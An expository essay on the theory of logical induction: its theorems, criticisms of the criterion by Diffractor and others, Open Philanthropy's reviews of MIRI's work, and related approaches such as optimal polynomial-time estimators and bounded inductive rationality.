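The Benford gambler enforces this. If the price were below 20 cents on infinitely many days, about 30.1% of the shares the gambler bought on those days would pay out in the long run. The gambler may lose money at first, but because the fraction converges, it stays above 25% after some bet. From then on, the gambler is ahead by at least 5 cents per bet, averaged over all its bets. If this takes 10,000 bets, the gambler is never down by more than about $2,000. The criterion only requires that some limit on losses exists, so the gambler exploits the market. If the price were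 too high on infinitely many days, another trader could sell.

Every logical inductor therefore passes the Benford test, provided the first digits of 3↑<sup>n</sup>3 are pseudorandom in this sense. Whether they are depends on the market, because the selection rules can use its prices. If a market had enough computing time to work out the digits by day n, the rule "pick the claims that cost more than 50 cents" would pick mostly true ones. The digits would then not be pseudorandom relative to that market, and the theorem would not require a price of 30.1 cents.

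Sometimes the frequency of true claims never converges. In one example from the 2016 paper, claims come in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on, like the coin predictions that EvOp had to handle, except that the parity of a late digit of π settles each batch. The frequency can keep shifting because each batch is larger than all the earlier ones combined. Garrabrant and colleagues again used sparse selections to prove a stronger theorem that covers this case. If the digits are hard to predict, the prices converge to 50 cents.

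The same example explains a qualification to the calibration theorem. Among claims that a logical inductor prices at about 80 cents, the fraction that are true converges to about 80% if it converges at all. Otherwise it keeps returning to about 80%, but it can stay far from that value for long periods.

### Doubt and its limits

Non-dogmatism, desideratum 6, holds in the following form. Let P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) be the limit of the price of φ.

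- If the axioms do not prove φ, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) < 1.
- If the axioms do not refute φ, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) > 0.

The proof of the second statement uses the trader who keeps buying shares as their price falls toward 0. The theorem covers only the limit, so on any particular day a logical inductor can give a sentence probability 0 or 1 without a proof, as long as the probability does not stay there.

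A further theorem says how small the limit can be. If the axioms do not refute φ, then

P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) ≥ C · 2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup>,

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. If one sentence needs a program 10 bits longer than another, its guaranteed minimum is about a thousand times smaller. The participants in the December 2013 workshop had wanted a minimum of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> for a sentence of length ℓ. A similar bound now follows from the criterion, and a long sentence with a simple pattern fares better under it.

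Logical inductors satisfy desideratum 7, which concerns whole theories. If a program can list a set of axioms, and the set is consistent with the axioms the market already uses, then the limiting probability that the first n axioms are all true never falls below some fixed positive number, however large n is. Logical inductors also satisfy desideratum 8, so in the limit they give every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. The reverse is false, because Solomonoff's method gives zero probability to the set of all bit sequences that record which sentences are true in some complete extension of Peano arithmetic. A logical inductor gives that set a positive probability because it satisfies desideratum 7.

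Conditional probabilities, desideratum 9, can come out above 100% on early days, when market prices may not yet reflect how "and" works. For example, if "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, φ would be 1,200% likely given ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such values at 100% and prove that the prices conditional on ψ are themselves a logical inductor for the axioms with ψ added, so all the other results apply to them too.

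### Knowing its own prices

The theorem on introspection, desideratum 10, is about a list of sentences φ<sub>n</sub> that a fast program can produce, with a lower bound a<sub>n</sub> and an upper bound b<sub>n</sub> for each. Choose any margins δ<sub>n</sub> that shrink to 0 and that a fast program can calculate. There are then errors ε<sub>n</sub>, also shrinking to 0, such that:

- If the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n is between a<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub> and b<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>n</sub>, the price of "φ<sub>n</sub> costs between a<sub>n</sub> and b<sub>n</sub> on day n" is above 1 − ε<sub>n</sub>.
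- If the price of φ<sub>n</sub> is below a<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>n</sub> or above b<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub>, the price of that statement is below ε<sub>n</sub>.

Suppose the bounds are 69 and 71 cents and the margin is 0.1 cents. If φ<sub>n</sub> costs 70 cents on a late day, the market assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that the price is within the bounds. If it costs 68 cents, that probability is near 0. If it costs 69.05 cents, which is within the margin, the theorem guarantees nothing. Without the margin, the theorem would be false, because a sentence can refer to its own price, as in the brain scanner example.

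Garrabrant and colleagues had wondered how many levels of knowing that it knows something a reasoner should have. Since φ<sub>n</sub> can itself be a sentence about prices, applying the theorem repeatedly covers any fixed number of levels, though the market may take longer to learn each successive level.

Self-trust, desideratum 11, concerns prices on a later day f(n). The function f can grow very fast, but a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). One result is that, as n grows, the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n gets arbitrarily close to the market's expected value for the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day f(n). If the market assigns equal probability to later prices of 30 and 70 cents, today's price should be about 50 cents.

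The main theorem is closer to the original desideratum. Let X<sub>n</sub> be 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 if it is false. Let w<sub>n</sub> be 0 if the later price of φ<sub>n</sub> is at most p and 1 if it is above p + δ<sub>n</sub>, with a straight-line rise in between. If E<sub>n</sub> stands for the market's expected value on day n, then

E<sub>n</sub>(X<sub>n</sub> · w<sub>n</sub>) ≥ p · E<sub>n</sub>(w<sub>n</sub>) − error,

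where the error shrinks to 0 as n grows. Suppose p is 0.9 and E<sub>n</sub>(w<sub>n</sub>) is 0.5, so that the market thinks it about 50% likely that the later price will be above 90 cents. Then the left side is at least about 0.45. Dividing by 0.5 gives a probability of at least about 90% for φ<sub>n</sub>, supposing that the market will later be at least that confident. This holds even if φ<sub>n</sub> costs only 50 cents today.

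If E<sub>n</sub>(w<sub>n</sub>) shrinks to 0, the error can be as large as the quantities on both sides, so the theorem barely constrains what the market would believe in such an unlikely case. The theorem also depends on w<sub>n</sub> rising gradually. Let φ<sub>n</sub> mean "the market's price for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the later price turns out to be exactly 50 cents, φ<sub>n</sub> is false, so today's market should disagree with that price, and it does. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would require the market to trust its later price even in this case.

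### The desiderata that remain

Logical inductors satisfy the first twelve desiderata in these qualified forms. They cannot satisfy number 13, Gaifman inductivity, because no computable method that is coherent in the limit can, but they come fairly close. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price that a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic assigns on day n to "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to $1. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which means that there is no such proof of any length, converges to something strictly between $0 and $1, by non-dogmatism.

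LIA fails desideratum 14 because its search for prices is far too slow to use. It also fails 15 because it works on whatever its traders trade and cannot weigh the value of an answer against the computation needed to find it. An engineer who asks about a beam, for example, cannot tell LIA to concentrate on beams.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the last two cases interesting but unclear. For desideratum 16, a market's prices give the probability of a claim conditional on Fermat's last theorem being false, as long as the theorem's negation has a positive price. But the theorem is proved, so the price of its negation converges to 0, and no result guarantees that the ratio of two prices converging to 0 will be sensible. For desideratum 17, a logical inductor's prices can begin to reflect that a theory implies an old observation long after the observation was made, which cannot happen with an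 ideal Bayesian. But none of the theorems above determines how much the theory's price should then rise.

### No deadline

All the positive results hold "from some day onward" or in the limit, and no program can calculate when that day comes. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and output a day from which the price of φ stays within 25 cents of its limit. Someone could then run the market up to that day and check the price. It would be at least 75 cents if φ is provable, because the limit is then $1, and at most 25 cents if φ is refutable, because the limit is then $0. The price would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do for Peano arithmetic.

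The argument applies to every computable logical inductor, so a better algorithm than LIA would have the same problem. Any method whose outputs converge to coherent limits would have it too.

There is at least a limit on how *often* LIA can make some mistakes. The gradual trader, for example, earns at least 10 cents each time a price swings between 40 and 60 cents. It never risks as much as $1, so its copy with a $1 budget can trade freely. If the trader were tenth on LIA's list, that copy could never win more than 3 · 2<sup>11</sup>, or 6,144 dollars, so the price could swing at most 61,440 times after the trader joined. But the price could stay still for 10<sup>100</sup> days before the last swing. A real trader would probably also be much further down the list, and each further place doubles the limit.

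### Ruining the first trillion days

One way to test whether a definition is too broad is to look for the worst thing that satisfies it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. A good candidate is therefore a logical inductor whose prices have been changed arbitrarily on finitely many days.

If every price LIA sets on the first trillion days is changed to 0, the result is still a logical inductor. Suppose an efficient trader exploited the altered market. LIA has only finitely many nonzero prices each day, so a second efficient trader can store the changes in its program and, after the trillionth day, make the same trades that the first trader makes in the altered market. Their holdings then differ only by what they traded during the first trillion days, which is worth a limited amount in any world.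 The second trader would therefore exploit the original LIA, which no efficient trader can do.

The criterion therefore doesn't constrain prices on any particular day, and nobody can show that a reasoner violates it by examining its prices up to some date, however foolish they are. Mistakes that recur forever can violate it, even if they are rare. If a market priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents on one day in every billion, forever, a trader could buy on those days and make 50 cents each time.

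The choice of polynomial time for the traders also matters less than it seems to. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* describes a new market that keeps only the original market's prices from day 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> for each n. Days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 become days 1, 2, 3 and 4, and so on, with the deductive process renumbered in the same way. No exponential-time trader can exploit the new market. If one could, a polynomial-time trader could make the same trades in the original market on those days, because it is allowed much more running time by then. A polynomial-time inductor therefore already contains an exponential-time one, and the choice of class largely determines how one numbers the days.

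### Good prices that the criterion rejects

One way to test whether a definition is too narrow is to look for something good that it excludes, and an average of two good forecasters seems like a candidate. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* describes one logical inductor that can't predict certain claims and prices them at about 50 cents, and a much stronger one that has had time to work them out. Their average price is about 75 cents for each true claim and 25 cents for each false one. A trader can make about 25 cents each time by buying the claims priced at 75 cents and selling those priced at 25, so the average is not a logical inductor.

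The exclusion seems right here, because if every claim that a reasoner calls 75% likely turns out to be true, the reasoner is failing to use information in its own probabilities. The example shows that mixing good reasoners does not always produce another good one, which is a fact about reasoning rather than an accident of the definition.

A more troubling case comes from *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018), in which a researcher writing as Diffractor proved that no market whose prices never change can meet the criterion. A logical inductor's limiting prices P<sub>∞</sub> are what it would believe after thinking forever, yet a trader would exploit a market that could use them from the first day.

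For the proof, suppose the language has symbols b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub> and so on for bits that the axioms say nothing about. Exactly one of the 1,024 possible values for the first ten bits is correct, so their prices must sum to $1, and at least one must cost no more than a tenth of a cent. Each day, the trader sells whatever it bought the day before and spends $1 on shares of the next sentence on a list that includes every possible value of the first n bits, for every n. Because prices never change, it gets its dollar back each time and can never lose more than $1. When it reaches the cheapest of the 1,024 possibilities, it owns at least 1,024 shares, and there is a world in which they all pay. With twenty bits, it owns more than a million, and the number keeps growing with more bits, so its possible winnings have no limit. In an ordinary logical inductor, prices move, so this trader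 may have to sell at a loss.

A market can even fail the criterion by pricing false sentences at exactly 0 before the deductive process refutes them. Suppose a fast program lists false sentences that will take a long time to refute, and a market prices the nth one at 0 on day n. A trader can take n shares of it that day for free. The shares will never pay out, but until the sentence is refuted, they are worth n dollars in some world that has not been ruled out, so the trader counts as exploiting the market. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n must approach 0 as n grows, but it cannot be 0 every day.

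In both cases, the trader never has to collect any money. Diffractor suggested two ways to change the definition of exploitation:

- Ignore winnings that are unlimited only in a set of worlds with probability zero.
- Require the trader's net worth to grow toward infinity in some world, instead of just reaching higher and higher peaks.

A reply under the post sketched an argument that the second change would not help. The trader could look for a series of claims φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub> and so on such that a share in the conjunction of the first n costs at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, and spend 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on each conjunction. It would spend at most $1 in total and own at least one share of every conjunction. In a world where all the claims are true, its wealth would grow without limit.

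### Success on every deductive process

Demski discussed the problem online in 2021. He found Diffractor's result puzzling but "far from damning", and described unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion under which traders have to actually make the money. Prices that never change can meet this criterion, so it does not exclude P<sub>∞</sub>.

A weaker criterion might also let in bad algorithms. Demski answered that the 2016 paper had concentrated on the wrong property. The original definition applies to one list of prices and one deductive process. Suppose process A publishes that every b<sub>n</sub> is true, and process B publishes that every b<sub>n</sub> is false. Someone could calculate a logical inductor's prices for A and write a program that prints them whatever the actual process publishes. These prices would meet the criterion on A, even though the program learns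 nothing from A, and would be terrible on B.

Demski therefore thought the paper should have required a *universal* logical inductor, a method that takes a deductive process's output so far and meets the criterion for every such process. LIA already does this, since the same construction works for any deductive process. Fixed prices cannot, even under the weaker criterion, because no single price for b<sub>1</sub> suits both A and B.

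As Demski remembered the theorem, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one for every process, so the two criteria accept the same methods when success is required for every process. The original is too narrow for judging fixed sets of prices, but not for judging methods that learn. This also suggests that researchers should check early whether a definition applies to the right kind of object. Diffractor's example is a finished set of beliefs, whereas logical induction was supposed to describe how a reasoner reaches them.

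Demski described the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. In a later discussion, he gave a somewhat different version, in which the two criteria agree whenever the inductor is computable. He added that this description was not quite adequate either. He had not written up the work when a reader asked about it. In August 2026, a participant in another online discussion still gave Diffractor's result as the reason for abandoning logical induction.

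## Judging from outside whether the problem was solved

Diffractor's result raises doubts about whether the criterion captures good reasoning. An outsider also has to ask whether the theorems are correct and whether the theory helps make advanced AI systems reliable, as MIRI intended. These questions can have different answers, because theorems about a bad definition can still be correct, and a good definition may be of no use to engineers.

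The largest outside assessment took place in 2016, shortly before *Logical Induction* came out. Open Philanthropy, a funder run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI sent it five recent results that it considered noteworthy:

- the paper on inductive coherence
- the paper on EvOp and unbounded delays
- a paper about a theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs
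- an unfinished paper on prediction by Vadim Kosoy
- logical induction, which nobody had yet written up.

The 2015 paper on the Benford test was not among them.

Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers took part in the reviews. None of the academics saw the work on logical induction, because MIRI still wanted to keep it confidential. Only Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the funder, and Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisers, assessed it. Christiano was not really an outsider, since he had written *Reflective Oracles* with two MIRI researchers the year before.

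### The reviews of the earlier papers

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), external reviewers estimated how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, and advisers rated how promising each paper was as AI safety research.

| Paper | Difficulty | Advisers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | About 20 people in the world could start at once and finish in well under a year | "Fairly typical" (one adviser), "less promising than usual" (another) |
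| Inductive coherence | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| EvOp | A day or two for a good graduate student (one reviewer), or a couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write a correct proof (another) | Either "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

The reviewers found few mathematical mistakes. One thought the theorems about inductive coherence seemed correct. Another found several gaps in the proof about EvOp, including a step that treated a random quantity as fixed, but suspected it could be repaired with considerable effort. Taylor then published clarifications, and MIRI added them to the paper.

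The reviewers' main doubts were about the definitions. One reviewer saw no reason to care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next, and suspected that no program can tell how close an inductively coherent algorithm's current probability is to its limit. This suspicion was right, for the same reason that logical inductors have no computable deadline. Another reviewer wanted natural examples where the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't.

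In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He wrote that the standard example is giving a positive probability to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic being true together. Solomonoff's method and Demski's original prior both give that a probability of zero.

The reviewers of EvOp were harsher. One thought the setting was too general to be useful. Another said that assuming unlimited computing power was close to self-defeating when the question was about reasoners who lack it. The second reviewer also asked why the paper had not tried the simplest standard method, which gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially as its errors add up.

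Soares replied that the coin example in the paper is a counterexample to this method. When the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler who always predicts heads has a much lower total error than the best forecaster. If a forecaster's weight is *e* to the power of minus its total error, the gambler's weight is about 10<sup>72</sup> times the best forecaster's, so the method assigns heads a probability of almost 1.

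Soares otherwise accepted much of the criticism. He thought neither paper was compelling by itself, and that the difficulty of combining them was what mattered. Before the reviews, he had given a 20% chance that an external reviewer would judge the paper on inductive coherence "good", and an 8% chance for the one on EvOp.

One adviser came close to the same view, writing that the difficulty of reconciling MIRI's two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than inductive coherence itself. A reviewer of EvOp did not expect its methods to lead to significant further work, but MIRI (2016) answered that the two papers had led directly to logical induction. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence about the later theory, because the academics were judging work on two separate halves of the problem and had not seen the solution.

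Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead.

### A better review of logical induction

Open Philanthropy's next grant to MIRI was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains the decision mainly by citing a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

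This is the strongest outside endorsement of logical induction from that period, but it is hard to weigh. The write-up doesn't name the reviewer or give reasons, so readers can't tell whether the praise was for the mathematics, the definition or the possible uses. The size of the grant is not a good measure either, partly because the funder had by then made several others in the same area and worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement.

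Most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. When it later gave MIRI a two-year grant of about $2.65 million, it saw the basic arguments for and against much as before.

### How much of good reasoning the criterion covers

In 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues claimed only that the criterion captures "a portion" of what it means to reason well about logical facts. In the comments under Yuan's post, several mathematicians and philosophers asked how large that portion is.

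Corfield's test was analogy, which he considered central to how mathematicians decide what to believe. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler found that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals π<sup>2</sup>/6 by treating (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial, whose roots determine its coefficients. The theorem that justifies this step came much later. A theory of mathematical belief should have some place for hunches like Euler's.

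Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, answered that a logical inductor detects any analogy that an efficient program can detect. Suppose a fast program lists two series of hard claims, φ<sub>n</sub> about one kind of object and ψ<sub>n</sub> about another, and the nth claims are usually both true or both false. The prices of φ<sub>n</sub> and ψ<sub>n</sub> then come close together, except where the market has an even better way to predict when the claims differ.

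Mike Shulman, a mathematician, found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies come as two matched lists. Benson-Tilsen then argued more generally that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow some efficient procedure, a trader can use the same procedure, so the market must eventually predict at least as well as the mathematicians do.

This argument shows how strong the criterion is, but it doesn't explain analogy. It only implies that a trader that is good at analogies, if one exists, is somewhere on an infinite list. Yuan thought that how people use analogies was probably a question for cognitive science, and that the theory was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think.

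The mathematician John Baez wanted a theory that accounts for the resources that thinking uses, as economists' models of "bounded rationality" do. Soares hoped that logical induction would lead to one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that logical induction still sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. It also credits logical inductors with avoiding a mistake common in earlier models, that of treating the output of a fixed calculation as if it were a random event.

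A different complaint is that the theory contains too much logic. *itaibn0's Shortform* argues that the essential idea is a market that runs forever, in which claims can take arbitrarily long to pay out and traders use every computable strategy. On this view, labelling the claims with logical sentences and connecting them through proofs is an arbitrary addition that hides this idea. This is plausible as a description of LIA, which uses proofs only to rule out worlds. But the original question was about unproved mathematical statements, and the theorems about self-reference need a language in which sentences can refer to prices.

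### The argument about guarantees without a deadline

The most detailed criticism came from a blogger called Rob, who accepted the theorems but thought the criterion too weak to single out good algorithms. Kosoy and others replied in the discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*.

Rob compared two ways of finding where a function equals zero. To find the square root of 2, for example, one can use Newton's method. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is within about two millionths of the answer. One can also go through all the fractions in an arbitrary order and keep the best so far. This converges too, but the first trillion fractions might all be larger than 1,000. A definition that requires only convergence accepts both methods, so it doesn't capture the advantage of Newton's method, which is its speed.

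LIA adds one trader a day, so on any given day nearly all of its infinitely many traders have had no influence. If LIA were changed to stop adding traders after some extremely large number, it would no longer be guaranteed to meet the criterion, but its prices would match the original LIA's for longer than anyone will live. Rob concluded that if LIA or something like it turned out to work well in practice, the criterion would not be the reason.

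Kosoy replied that many respectable results in computer science hold only in the limit, and that logical induction was an existence proof rather than a practical algorithm. A shortened list would still protect the market from every trader on it. Rob had compared LIA to a program that tries to write literature by generating every possible string of characters, but LIA could list traders with short programs first, since simple patterns are more likely to matter.

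Another commenter argued that it would be unreasonable to demand a date after which no trader can make a large profit. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 claims is true and the market has no way to tell them apart. Each costs about a tenth of a cent, so a trader whose program happens to contain the right answer can multiply its stake by a thousand. Such cases keep arising no matter how long the market has run. One can reasonably ask for a limit on each trader's total winnings, and LIA has one.

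A commenter called Alex still thought the comparison with other results about limits was too generous. If someone finds an algorithm that takes n<sup>12</sup> steps, which is too slow to use, there is reason to hope for a faster one. But no improvement to LIA could provide a computable date by which its probabilities are accurate, because no method with coherent limits has such a date.

By the end, the two sides mostly agreed. Rob allowed that a version with a well-chosen order of traders might perform well. The commenter who had defended the lack of a common deadline used logical induction in research, but thought it unlikely that any practical algorithm would look much like it, partly because it is so hard to find prices at which traders stop trading. Rob's argument about LIA as a program is convincing, and it also shows that meeting the criterion is poor evidence that an algorithm is good.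 Kosoy's more modest point still holds, because before 2016 nobody knew that one computable method could have all these properties.

### Whether an ideal helps engineers

MIRI had never planned to run LIA. Soares wrote that researchers were starting from ideals such as Solomonoff induction and working towards less idealized methods. The algorithm for inductive coherence had a doubly exponential running time, which made it far too slow to use, but for Soares the main point was that inductive coherence was computable, unlike Solomonoff induction.

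Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, made the same comparison in a table for a talk. For probability theory, the table lists the axioms and Solomonoff induction as an ideal algorithm. For logical uncertainty, it lists LIA as the algorithm but has three question marks in place of the axioms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls logical induction "an early attempt" at an analogue of Solomonoff induction for mathematical uncertainty.

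The comparison is reassuring only if ideals of this kind lead to practical methods. In 2017, Dewey published a long assessment of MIRI's attempts to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, including its work on logical uncertainty. Dewey estimated a roughly 25% chance that such work would apply to advanced AI systems.

The main reason was that Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. The obvious candidates were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose actions. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was hoping for much more than that. One might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction without learning anything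 about how the network works or might fail.

Dewey also had doubts because few AI researchers supported this line of work, even among those who thought carefully about safety. This lowered Dewey's estimate of the chance that it would help significantly to about 20%. Dewey was about 75% confident in a different approach, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that succeeded, MIRI's theory would have little to add, so Dewey's final estimate was about 10%. Dewey considered this enough to justify some funding, and thought it would be wrong to put the chance that MIRI was nearer the truth as low as 1%.

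Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples of useful theory. He also thought that small mistakes early in a design could cause serious problems later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security holes decades later.

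Bayes' theorem is a good example for Soares's side, since researchers use it to justify and understand machine learning methods. But people can also carry out a Bayesian calculation, at least in simple cases, and the corrected cone formula took one line, while nobody can work through a calculation with LIA.

The 2016 advisers had raised a more specific objection to the paper they were reviewing, and it also applies to logical induction. A system with excellent guarantees in the limit may still be dangerously certain of something false today, and one that fails to notice a pattern may be perfectly safe if it knows that it is unsure. One adviser preferred research like the work on *Q-learning*, a popular method for training systems by reward. Researchers found that Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its options are, and they developed a version that corrects this bias. Soares agreed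 that such work was valuable but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI.

### Logical induction in 2026

Mathematicians still present the theory as a possible tool for AI safety. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, uses the theory in a discussion of programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. A theorem related to Gödel's work implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other.

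FairBot's test either finds a proof within its limits or does not. A program that meets an unfamiliar opponent may need an intermediate level of confidence, such as 80%, that the opponent will cooperate. Levine suggests logical induction as a precise account of how a program could hold such beliefs and revise them as proofs arrive. This is close to what Soares and Fallenstein wanted in 2015, when they asked how programs should reason about other programs. But Levine offers it as a definition, not as software, and that discussion ends with an open problem about the length of proofs. Some theories of bounded agents also use the criterion.

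Levine's survey also bears on the 2016 advisers' most confident judgement. They strongly agreed that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, according to Levine, even the engineers who design AI systems often cannot understand how a system thinks, except by reading the text it writes while reasoning. Soares had already accepted that the first very capable systems would probably arrive without a principled account of their reasoning. He disagreed with the advisers mainly about how hard it would then be to make those systems safe.

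## What happened when other problems were attacked this way

Logical induction turned an informal question into an exact definition with theorems about it, whatever its value to engineers. But one success is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because even a method that usually fails will sometimes work. Several researchers, including some who developed logical induction, have tried to formalize similar problems, with mixed results.

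### A rival theory of the same uncertainty

In the year that *Logical Induction* came out, Vadim Kosoy of MIRI proposed a quite different definition. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a friend who sees the number 7614829 on a passing car and offers to pay $10 if it is prime, against $1 if it is not. About one number in 16 of this size is prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the probability to a little over 20%, so the bet looks good. (It loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

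Kosoy's theory is about collections of yes-or-no questions, with a probability distribution over the questions of each size k. An estimator is a program that answers each question with a number, in a time that is polynomial in k. Its error is the average squared distance between its answers and the truth, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. An estimator P is *optimal* if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

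error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k<sup>2</sup> and every other power of this kind. Suppose that 30% of the answers are "yes" and no fast program can tell which. Always answering 0.3 gives an error of 0.21, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

A polynomial-time test for primes exists, and an optimal estimator would use it on the car's number, so that example illustrates the limits of mental arithmetic better than the limits of computers. Cryptography has better examples. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, some yes-or-no questions about a function's input are so hard to answer from its output that always giving a probability of 1/2 is optimal.

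Kosoy supports this single condition much as Garrabrant and colleagues support theirs, by proving that sensible rules follow from it. Under suitable assumptions, optimal estimators are calibrated, and their estimates for mutually exclusive claims add up correctly. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives the same result as estimating A only among cases where B holds.

It is harder to determine when optimal estimators exist. Kosoy proved that they exist for every collection of questions if the program receives a short hint for each size, with a different allowance for ε. This isn't very informative, because the hint can be the best short program. A stronger theorem needs no hints, but it covers only questions that a fast program can generate together with their answers or unbiased estimates of those answers. For example, a program can multiply two random primes and generate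 a question about a digit of the smaller one, with the answer available because the program chose the primes. The estimator generates many solved examples, tries every sufficiently short program on them, and uses the one with the smallest error.

This estimator is as fast as the programs it is compared with, up to a polynomial, whereas LIA takes far longer than its traders. But the estimator applies to fewer questions. Kosoy doubted that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, because nobody knows how long a bet on it would take to settle. A logical inductor assigns a probability to that sentence as it does to any other. Two researchers who start from the same informal question can therefore reach different definitions, each with good theorems, because they disagree about which questions should have a probability.

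### Self-trust and decisions

MIRI's 2014 agenda also included the problems of how a program can trust a smarter successor and how it should choose among actions. Neither has a criterion comparable to the one for logical induction, and *Embedded Agency* still described both as open in 2019.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes it hard for a program to trust its successor. Suppose a program will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves is true. It can prove this only for a successor with weaker axioms than its own, so the axioms would have to get weaker with each generation. Logical inductors avoid part of the problem because they trust their own later prices, but that theorem is about beliefs and doesn't determine when a program should build a successor.

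Decision theory has plenty of test cases but little agreement about the answers. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable forecaster has already put $1 million in the closed box only if the forecast was that the player would take it alone. Some people would take only the closed box, because players who do so end up rich. Others would take both, because the contents are already fixed. Almost everyone agrees that each possible value of a late digit of π should get a probability of 10%, so that example can rule out a bad proposal. Newcomb's problem can't be used this way until people agree on the right choice.

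There is also a technical obstacle to using a logical inductor's prices to work out what would follow from each action and then taking the best one. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and the prices imply that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. Any bet about what would have followed from taking the $10 is then cancelled, so no trader profits by correcting the mistake. Garrabrant described difficulties of this kind in 2017. Making the program occasionally act at random would help, because every action would sometimes get tested, but it seems odd to require this of a rational agent.

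Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by considering only rewards that the agent actually receives. Their agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it chooses an option, announces an estimate of its reward between $0 and $1, and then receives the reward. Its rivals, called hypotheses, are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent meets the criterion if two conditions hold:

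- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has tested that hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises in those tests falls without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 40 cents and a bet that pays $1 if some distant binary digit of π is a 1. One hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 50 cents on average, so the hypothesis gains about a cent per test and the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The agent's estimates must then rise to at least 49 cents. Its average reward must match its estimates, so it must choose the bet at least 90% of the time. Hypotheses that promise 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on raise this minimum toward 100%.

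The criterion also handles a decision problem that refers to the agent facing it. Option A pays 50 cents, and option B pays $1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that knew it would choose A would prefer B, and one that knew it would choose B would prefer A, so no such agent can exist. An agent that meets the new criterion learns that B pays nothing when it chooses B, and it chooses A nearly every time.

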